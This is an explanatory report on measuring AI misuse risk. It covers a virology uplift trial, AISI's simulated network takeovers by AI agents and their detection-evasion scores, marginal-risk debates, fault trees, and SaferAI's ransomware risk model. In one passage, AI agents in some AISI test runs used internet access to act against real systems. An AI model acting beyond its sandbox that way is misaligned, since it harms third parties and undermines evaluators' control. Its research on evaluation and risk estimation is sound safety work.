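The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial had nine successes in total, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. They calculated that a trial with these completion rates would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

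The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability of at least some uplift. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It also doesn't estimate the uplift for a whole project.

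It seems safe to conclude that mid-2025 AI systems did not turn typical beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people who had them did not achieve the main outcome. An uplift of five or ten times on a typical task also seems unlikely for people like these, but the trial can't rule out a doubling. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both were far too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work is, but may have been right about how much AI helps.

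Whether a 1.4-fold uplift matters depends on who would attempt an attack. A terrorist group might include a trained biologist, work for two years instead of eight weeks, and keep trying after failures. It would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate steps, all of which the trial left out. AI might help more or less with those parts than with the ones tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

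The trial ended in August 2025, and newer AI systems were available by the time the results came out in February 2026. No comparable trial with 2026 systems appears to have been published, so the best physical evidence on biological uplift concerns systems more than a year old. Any trial that takes eight weeks in a laboratory and months of analysis will tend to have this problem. A developer could reduce it by running a shorter trial before release, but the tasks would then have to be easier or the participants more skilled.

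### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically, because researchers can build a complete target and let an AI system attack it without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeovers, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best system, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed twice as many takeovers.

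These networks were easy targets. The AI system started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. No human defenders were watching, the usual defensive software was missing, and the system faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access.

AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December two OpenAI systems had taken over the hardest one, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

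| Simulated network | AI system | AISI's report | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
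| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts per system, small differences such as the improvement from three successes to six could be luck, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 is too large to be luck. The results also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind The Last Ones, compared seven systems and found that they got further as the computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off. A well-funded attacker might therefore do better than the test suggests.

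*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was also easier than a real network. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a misconfigured router gave the AI systems a better starting position than AISI had intended. The AI systems' own safeguards were also off.

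The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the network's security design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test may overstate the danger to a well-defended bank and understate it for a town council with old software.

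The biggest gap in the evidence is how these systems perform against defenders who are looking for them. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a benchmark that includes defended networks, found that GPT-5.5 could chain several kinds of attack together but that AI agents still found complete takeovers and staying unnoticed hard. The security firm Irregular later reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the system averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, and that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking into Zero Energy, but there is little sign that it was better at hiding, since GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% on the evasion tasks.

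More realism can also make a test dangerous. AISI used to give its AI agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that followed. The Zero Energy runs had no internet access, which was safer but left the systems without tools that a real attacker could use.

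None of these simulations measured uplift. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not test how much the systems could help a human attacker. A takeover of Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168 and took about 15 hours. That cost may matter more than the success rate, because criminals who could never afford a team of experts might be able to afford hundreds of such attempts. Simulations cannot show how many criminals would try or whom they would target, so analysts currently have to rely on expert estimates.

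### How much cybercrime there is already

To say how much harm AI adds, an analyst needs to know how much there would be without it. Estimates differ widely even for cybercrime, which happens every day. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two. One, from early 2026, puts the worldwide cost at about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90% interval from 100 billion to one trillion. The other is the 16.6 billion dollars that victims reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, in 859,532 complaints. The first figure is about 30 times the second.

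The two numbers count different things. The FBI's total includes only losses reported to one American office, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. The 500 billion figure was produced after a review of 27 earlier estimates. It combines a survey of British businesses and a survey of American individuals, both scaled up to the whole world, with global spending on cybersecurity. It includes the costs of responding to attacks and defending against them, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough guide to scale and do not assume that the larger number is right.

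The choice of baseline greatly changes the estimated harm. Suppose an AI system increases cybercrime by 10%. The extra harm is 50 billion dollars a year using the central estimate, with an interval of 10 to 100 billion, but under two billion using the FBI's figure. Two analysts who agree about the AI system could therefore disagree by a factor of 30 about the harm. Counting defence spending as harm also means that measured harm could rise even as losses to criminals fell, if companies spent heavily on security because they feared AI.

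The smaller, less complete figure may be more useful for detecting change. An extra 50 billion dollars would be undetectable in an estimate that could be wrong by hundreds of billions. Annual reports compiled the same way each year are also biased, but if the bias stays roughly constant, a sudden rise would be visible. Analysts would still have to work out whether AI had caused the rise or people had become more willing to report.

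Biological attacks, by contrast, are so rare that the baseline is small and poorly known. Converting a 1.4-fold increase in a beginner's chance of success into expected deaths also requires some idea of how many people would try. When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biology as to cybercrime, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit.

### Why baselines get harder to find

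The cybercrime estimate is also flawed as a baseline because it includes some of the harm that an analyst wants to attribute to AI. Anterola and colleagues label it the "no-AI" level, but it dates from 2026, when some criminals were already using AI. The error will grow with each new estimate, because no country separately counts crimes committed without AI.

Experiments have a similar problem. To create a group without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block AI companies' websites and the AI summaries that now appear in ordinary search results. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group reported using AI occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but the condition was artificial, because few people now look things up online without AI. Participants in a future trial may already have spent years learning with it. Comparing them with a group that has no AI would measure the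 effect of AI as a whole, but not what a new system adds for somebody who already uses last year's.

The alternatives to a new system also keep improving, including open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight systems performed about as well on cyber tests as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The strongest open-weight system, GLM-5.2, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones it got about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 per run, compared with about $85 for either Claude system.

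Once a developer has released an open-weight system, nobody can withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. A dangerous ability that appears first in a closed system may therefore become part of the baseline within a year. Defenders can use the delay to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. A risk estimate that leaves out the delay omits one of the main benefits of restricting a system for a few months.

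### Marginal risk

Many developers and researchers respond to this by asking about marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with everything else available. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a freely downloadable system can already give an attacker the same help, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits.

How much risk a system adds depends on what it is compared with. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's policy on cyberattacks compares its systems with a world "without generative AI". OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not name a comparison, but OpenAI also uses marginal risk to account for other developers' behaviour. A system could add a great deal of risk by Google DeepMind's standard and almost none beyond what a competitor released last month, so two companies could reach different conclusions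 without either being wrong about its own system.

The objection to marginal risk is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each new release raises expected harm by 5% compared with the systems already on the market. Every developer can truthfully say that its contribution is small. After 15 releases, expected harm has roughly doubled, but no assessment has recorded this because each one included the previous increases in its baseline.

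Two developers with equally dangerous systems ready to release can each argue that an attacker could use the other's, so its own release adds no risk. If both then release, the whole increase in risk is missing from both assessments. Anterola and colleagues worry about a related race to the bottom, in which a company with strict standards comes under pressure to match a laxer competitor. The companies acknowledge that the total risk depends on what all of them do.

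Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a company controls only its own release, and that it would be unfair to hold it responsible for the risk from earlier ones. That is a reasonable position for a company but a poor one for a government, which has to protect the public from the total risk and can regulate all developers together. A regulator that accepted only marginal assessments could approve every release correctly and still end up with a level of risk it would have rejected at the start.

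One solution is to report two figures: the risk a system adds to today's alternatives, and the risk compared with a fixed date in the past. The fixed comparison needs measurements from that date, which nobody can collect afterwards. Hong and colleagues' internet-only group is therefore more useful than the inconclusive result suggests. In the summer of 2025, with almost no help from AI, 55.3% of its 76 beginners succeeded in growing cells and 6.6% completed the three central tasks. Those figures can serve as the starting point if somebody repeats the tasks with newer systems, although the new participants will also have better videos, better websites and more experience of AI.

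## Models that calculate risk from chains of events

Measuring how much AI helps with one step of an attack is not enough to estimate harm, because the attacker still has to succeed at all the other steps. Engineers calculate the probability of a whole chain of events from the probability of each event, as aircraft manufacturers do for failures too rare to test. This method can estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened, so it is an obvious candidate for assessing AI risk.

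### Fault trees, event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

The best-known early example is the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work. His team had no record of core melts in commercial reactors to count, so they calculated their expected frequency from the behaviour of pipes, pumps, valves and operators.

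The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and traces the consequences. At each safety system the tree splits into two branches, one where the system works and one where it fails, and each path ends in a different outcome. A fault tree, which aircraft manufacturers also use, works backwards from one failure, such as emergency cooling that does not start, to its possible causes. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

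Suppose a large pipe in a nuclear plant bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling fails after one burst in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of one core melt in 100,000 years and one large release of radioactivity in a million years, even if neither has ever been observed.

The real study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and claimed that its probabilities were accurate to within about a factor of five in either direction. After several years of criticism, the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to check the work. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1978) approved of the event trees and fault trees and recommended using them more widely. But the reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low,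 and they were certain that the stated range of error was too narrow. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of failures that share a cause. The study had also struggled to quantify how operators would behave, including their ability to bring an accident under control.

In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Its ranking of the dangers was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful.

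### What reactors had that AI lacks

Rasmussen's team did have some data, although the reviewers complained about it. Owners of power stations and factories had used similar pumps and valves for years and had recorded how often they broke. The team also knew how the parts of a reactor affected each other, because engineers had designed it.

Modern AI systems offer neither advantage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) likens such a system, as a traditional risk analyst would see it, to "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". The paper contrasts this with a power grid, where an analyst can map how the generators, transformers and breakers connect, then combine their known failure rates. Nobody can yet divide an AI system into parts with their own failure rates. Its developers may also retrain it,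 and it may fail in ways nobody listed.

Analysts can get around this problem by leaving the inside of the AI system out of the diagram and breaking down the attack instead. A ransomware gang has to get into a company's network, move through it, copy files and encrypt them, whether or not it uses AI. Security firms have some records of how often gangs succeed at each step. Analysts then account for the AI system only by changing the numbers. This works reasonably well when people misuse AI to commit familiar crimes. It is much harder for a system that escapes its developers' control, because there are no past cases to break into steps, and the risk doesn't exist without AI, so there is no baseline to adjust.

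### The basic calculation

Suppose criminals attempt a five-step attack 1,000 times a year. They have a 50% chance of completing each step they reach, and an attack that completes all five does $1 million of damage. The chance of completing all five steps is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3.1%. That gives about 31 successful attacks and $31 million of damage a year.

If an AI system raises the chance of success at each of the five steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the attack rises to 7.8% and the expected damage rises two and a half times, to about 78 million dollars. If it instead makes one step certain and leaves the other four unchanged, the expected damage only doubles, to about 63 million dollars. A large improvement on a test of one step may therefore matter less than small improvements on tests of every step.

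Defenders can use the same calculation. If each step has a 60% chance of success, a security measure that lowers one step to 10% cuts the expected damage from 78 million dollars to 13 million. The reduction is the same for any step, so they can choose the one that is cheapest to block.

Real attacks rarely follow a single line, so the models include alternatives. If an attacker can try two independent ways into a network, with chances of success p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is

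P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If an attacker has two independent ways to get through a step, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of getting through is 75%. In the first example, adding a second way in at one step would raise the estimated damage from 31 million dollars to 47 million. An analyst who overlooks an alternative route will therefore underestimate the risk, even if every number in the model is right. But if trying one route would give away the other, the attacker has to pick one, and the extra route adds nothing unless it is better than the first.

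### Rough bands in place of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify precise probabilities for unprecedented events. In their framework, which they have turned into a workbook for developers and regulators, assessors instead choose probability bands that each span roughly a factor of ten, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Assessors begin by listing hazards. To avoid listing only widely discussed dangers, they go through the aspects of the AI system one by one, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as use the internet). For each hazard, they trace the pathways to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and consider how the damage might spread from one part of society to another.

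They then place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band. Murray and colleagues summarise the suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has some dangerous ability, a 10% chance that somebody then misuses it, and a 1% chance that the misuse leads to the harm. Multiplying these gives one in 2,000, which falls in the band from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. A risk matrix combines this likelihood band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give one of ten risk levels. The workbook then gathers all the scenarios into a report card. Assessors must record their evidence and assumptions for each estimate so that others can see where they disagree.

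Risk matrices are common in industry and have well-known faults. The risk analyst Cox (2008) described several in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Their resolution is poor. If each likelihood and severity band spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold. Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a severity band runs from $10 million to $100 million, and one likelihood band ends at 1% where the next begins. A 0.9% chance of losing $90 million can then be rated below a 1.1% chance of losing $11 million, although its expected loss is more than six times as large.

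| Risk | Probability | Damage | Expected damage | Place in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | $90 million | $810,000 | lower likelihood band |
| B | 1.1% | $11 million | $121,000 | higher likelihood band |

Risk A is nearly seven times larger, but the matrix ranks B above it. Cox found that matrices do worst when more likely events are less severe, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic risks usually follow that pattern, since small incidents are common and disasters are rare.

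Wisakanto and colleagues attach odds to each likelihood band because two assessors can mean very different things by "unlikely". This avoids one traditional fault, but the fault at the boundaries between bands remains. Wide bands don't overstate precision when assessors know only the order of magnitude, and a company could use the report card to find dangers it has not studied. But the report card would be a poor way to choose between two risks in neighbouring cells, or to show that a system falls just under a limit. Murray and colleagues raise the practical difficulty that going through every aspect of a general-purpose system can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

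### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, or collaborated with it. They prefer numbers with ranges around them to bands. Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, then remove combinations that are implausible or too similar to each other. For cyberattacks, the lists that they used as examples produce 560 combinations.
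2. **Break each scenario into parameters.** These are the same four quantities as in the example of the 100 criminal groups, except that each step of the attack has its own probability of success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Analysts fill in every parameter for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help, using crime statistics, past cases and advice from specialists.
4. **Pick key risk indicators.** These are measurable signs of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores. Analysts match each parameter to the benchmark with the most relevant tasks.
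5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judge how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation turns the parameters and their ranges into a range for the annual damage.

The second step requires a difficult choice about how finely to divide the attack. Short steps are easier to match with a benchmark and make it easier to see where the attacker gets stuck. But an expert who estimates the chances of three named ways of getting into the network will leave out other methods, including unusual ones, that a single estimate for "getting into the network" can cover. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that the combined figure does not describe any one attack. Murray and colleagues stop dividing when further division would add more error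 than it removes.

To test whether their reviewers checked the baseline figures, the researchers sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. The test is a good idea, but it involved only one reviewer, and an honest mistake might be harder to notice than a planted one.

The researchers chose benchmarks as indicators because uplift studies and teams of human testers, though they give richer evidence, are expensive, cover one AI system at a time, and go out of date quickly. Anyone can run a benchmark on next year's system and estimate the new risk without consulting the experts again. However, any weakness in the benchmark enters the risk estimate, and the experts have to guess what else a system with a given score could do.

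The last step uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each round, the computer draws one value for every parameter from an expert's stated range and multiplies the values together. After many thousands of rounds, the researchers can see how often annual damage exceeded any given amount. They draw all the values in a round from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimate for one step is combined with that pessimist's estimates for the others.

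### One ransomware scenario in detail

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and publishes the full baseline for one. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's files, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom to unlock the originals and keep the copies private.

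The analysts first estimated how many such gangs there are. They assumed there are about 700 ransomware affiliates, the crews that carry out attacks with software supplied by a larger criminal group. They estimated that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, 80 of those go after companies of this size, 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and ten of those usually get in through software flaws. Their range for the final number was 1 to 40 gangs.

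The researchers estimated the gang's yearly attempts in three ways, getting about 150 from its working hours, 350 from past successes and 400 from its need for regular income. They chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. For the steps of the attack, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics. They left out three tactics that did not apply or would have counted the same failure twice, and treated two preparatory ones as certain to succeed. Each of the other nine can fail. The attackers were given a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, for example, a 65% chance of then spreading through the network and an 80% chance of encrypting the files. The estimated chance that all nine succeed is 6.4%.

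The damage per success was about 815,000 dollars, of which 650,000 was the cost of recovery. The rest was the average ransom, which allows for the 70% of victims who pay nothing. The baseline is then:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Readers can check the figure because the reasoning is published, and the analysts partly checked it themselves. In their model, the ten gangs collect about 20 million dollars a year in ransoms. If every affiliate earned at a similar rate, the total would be around 600 million dollars, fairly close to the 813 million in ransom payments that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. This supports the ransom part of the model, but the check does not cover recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the estimated damage.

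A reader can also find problems. The analysts got the 350 attempts a year by dividing the number of past successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%. Their own nine steps give a rate of 6.4%, which would have produced about 550 attempts. The final figure would probably not have changed much, because they put more weight on working hours, but the example shows how an estimate in one part of a model can depend on an assumption about another. The wide ranges matter more. Multiplying the low ends for gangs and attempts gives 75 attempted attacks a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000, before accounting for success rates, damage or AI.

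### What the nine scenarios showed

The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate the uplift. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first is the best that existed when they ran their final simulations in October 2025. Leading systems then solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is a system that reliably solves everything in both.

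Nine human cybersecurity experts gave estimates through a formal elicitation, but only for the ransomware scenario described above, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. The model assumes that all attackers have full use of the AI system being assessed, so its estimates don't include any reduction in risk from safeguards.

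| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated effect of late-2025 AI on damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium firms | Phishing and altered invoices | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| One to three criminals | Data-rich organisations | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium firms | Stealing passwords for resale | Increase |
| Gang of about ten | Financial and online firms | Flooding services with traffic | Increase |
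| Gang of about ten | Smaller firms | Ransomware | Increase |
| Gang of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware | Decrease |
| Leading state-level hackers | Small power utility | Sabotage | Increase |
| Leading state-level hackers | Large power utility | Sabotage | Increase |
| Top state cyber unit | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage | Decrease |

Damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the estimates were higher still for an AI system that solves both benchmarks. The simulated experts expected AI to help amateurs most because it already writes convincing personal emails and gathers information on their recipients. Beyond that, the results show no clear pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones. In some scenarios AI increases damage mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by raising the chance of success or the damage from an attack. The number of attempts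 per attacker is never the main cause.

The simulated experts' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. They repeatedly mentioned defences that better hacking skill does little to overcome, such as offline backups and networks divided into separate sections. They also thought that whether a victim pays depends mostly on its finances, insurance and backups, which AI does not change. These claims are plausible, and a security team could test them without accepting any of the totals.

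The two decreases need explaining, since a criminal can always ignore an unhelpful tool. The simulated experts suggested that AI could mislead highly skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify a second cause in the arithmetic. The baselines often had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrow, even ones. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the method uses a distribution whose average is

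average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The baseline estimates for the number of gangs are 1 (low), 10 (most likely) and 40 (high), which give a weighted average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10. The expected damage then drops by about a quarter, although nobody has claimed that AI deters criminals.

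This makes it harder to follow the researchers' advice on using their results. They say the exact figures are not ready for decisions but could help with comparisons, such as which risks to tackle first. For reactors, the ranking was indeed more trustworthy than the total. But a comparison only cancels errors that affect both sides. Here people drew up the baseline and an AI system supplied most of the figures for uplift, so some of the measured difference comes from the change of estimator.

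### How far the estimates spread

The table compares the simulated experts' estimates with the baseline for the ransomware scenario. It gives the most likely value and the 5th-to-95th percentile range for four parameters.

| Parameter | Little or no AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50 to 80%) | 70% (45 to 86%) | 71% (46 to 89%) |
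| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% (60 to 90%) | 82% (69 to 93%) | 84% (69 to 95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.3m to $1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.4m to $1.5m) |

The most likely value of every parameter in the table rises with better AI, but the rise is small compared with the ranges. The largest change, from 10 gangs to 18, is well inside the original range of 1 to 40. Small increases across many parameters can still multiply into a large one, as in the invented five-step attack, so the uplift may still be important. But because the ranges are so wide, police could see almost any number of gangs in the next few years without contradicting the model.

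The human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did for the same scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities, which differed by less than 6% on average and by 15% at most. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, were sometimes 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the two results for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Since eight of the nine scenarios have only simulated estimates, the published increases may be systematically too low.

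The human estimates were also very lopsided. A minority of very high values raised the average total damage above about three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A decision-maker who looked at the average would therefore see a much greater danger than one who looked at the median, though both would be reading the result correctly. All four kinds of parameter contributed fairly evenly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them, such as the number of attackers, would leave most of the range in place.

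Some of the spread comes from the benchmarks. The method assumes that an AI system that can solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones, but real systems don't progress that neatly. Some benchmarks are also weak matches for their parameters. The researchers used Cybench for the size of the ransom because it contains cryptography puzzles, but conceded that the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. They had no suitable benchmark for tricking people, which the scenario with the largest uplift depends on.

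The model assumes that defences stay the same while attackers adopt AI, so it will overstate the damage if companies improve their security. It also overstates the damage by assuming that attackers always get past an AI system's safeguards. On the other hand, the nine scenarios leave out entirely new kinds of attack, because the researchers favoured attacks with a long history. They also don't cover all cybercrime, so they can't be added up to get a total.

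The model has a more basic limitation for catastrophes, because it gives a range for the expected annual damage, an average that can hide rare disasters. The experts described their uncertainty about this average but did not separately estimate how bad the worst single attack could be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed a given amount. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires that kind of estimate, because it sets a threshold of one billion dollars in a single incident.

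### When the steps depend on each other

The five-step attack's 3% success rate comes from multiplying the chances of passing each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. If the steps are instead fully linked, so that anyone who passes the first passes all the others, the whole attack succeeds half the time, the same rate as each step. With 1,000 attempts and one million dollars of damage per success, the damage is then 500 million dollars instead of 31 million.

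Dependence between steps also changes the uplift from AI. If AI raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the expected damage becomes about two and a half times as large when the steps are independent, but grows by only a fifth, from $500 million to $600 million, when they are fully linked. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the existing risk and overestimate how much AI multiplies it.

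Real attacks lie in between, often because one cause affects several steps. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, and the other half are unskilled and pass each step 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each step has a 50% success rate. But the skilled attackers complete all five steps 59% of the time and the unskilled ones almost never do, so about 30% of all attacks succeed. Measuring the five steps separately and multiplying the results would give an estimate of about 3%, roughly a tenth of the actual rate.

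A Bayesian network is a diagram designed for this situation. Each circle, called a node, stands for something uncertain, such as the attacker's skill or success at one step, and arrows show what influences what. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the example, an arrow would run from skill to each of the five steps. Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. After an attacker passes the first step, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of passing the next step rises from 50% to 82%. A risk model could be updated in the same way after an incident or a new test result.

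The first practical difficulty that Jackson and colleagues raise about using Bayesian networks for AI risk is filling in the probability tables. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Most AI scenarios have no data for these probabilities, so experts would have to supply them, including for combinations that nobody has seen.

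The other difficulty is feedback. The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but attackers and defenders react to each other. More break-ins lead companies to spend more on security. Break-ins then fall, and companies may relax. Analysts can represent this by making a copy of the network for each month or year and drawing arrows from one copy to the next. Every copy then needs its own tables, and the experts have to predict how quickly each side will react.

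SaferAI's nine scenarios use a simple form of Bayesian network that avoids most of this work. Because an attacker has to pass every step, the researchers only need to ask experts for the chance of passing each one given success at the previous step. They also let the benchmark score influence all the steps. In the example with the skilled attackers, the correct answers would be 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and close to 90% for the rest, which multiply to 30%. So the method can handle dependence if the experts think of it. They would have to realise that an attacker who has reached the fourth step is probably skilled, and the calculation would not show if they had forgotten this.

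Analysts could instead ask experts directly how strongly each pair of parameters moves together. That would take 10 estimates for five parameters and 45 for ten. Each expert on the ransomware scenario already had to estimate ten parameters at five levels of AI capability. Even estimates for every pair would miss some connections that appear only when three or more things happen together.

Rasmussen's team had the same problem in 1975. When they could not tell how closely a group of failures was linked, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which is the square root of their product. For the five-step attack, where the extremes are 3% and 50%, this gives 12.5% and damage of 125 million dollars. It is a reasonable guess when there is nothing better, but it gives a single figure where the evidence only supports a range. The Lewis review found the study's treatment of linked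 failures inadequate.

Easier attacks will probably attract more criminals, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's model still does not link the estimate of attackers' success to the estimate of how many attackers there will be. The experts do estimate how AI would change the number of attackers.

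## Expert judgement and forecasts

Most of the numbers in a risk model for AI come from people's judgement. SaferAI, for example, had to ask cybersecurity specialists how many more gangs would take up ransomware if an AI system did the difficult parts, because nobody has data on that. Specialists have knowledge that isn't in any database, but they may not be good at turning it into probabilities. Jackson and colleagues include the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts in their list of obstacles to better risk models. Estimates are well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

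Without guidance, experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, stay close to the first number they hear, and defer to the most senior person in the room. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for limiting these tendencies.

### From private estimates to a combined one

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is one widely used procedure. Analysts could use it to estimate how many of 100 attempts by a certain kind of gang would get into a certain kind of company.

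1. Each expert reads the same evidence and privately writes down the lowest plausible number, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. Asking for the extremes first makes it harder to settle on a favourite number and build a narrow range around it.
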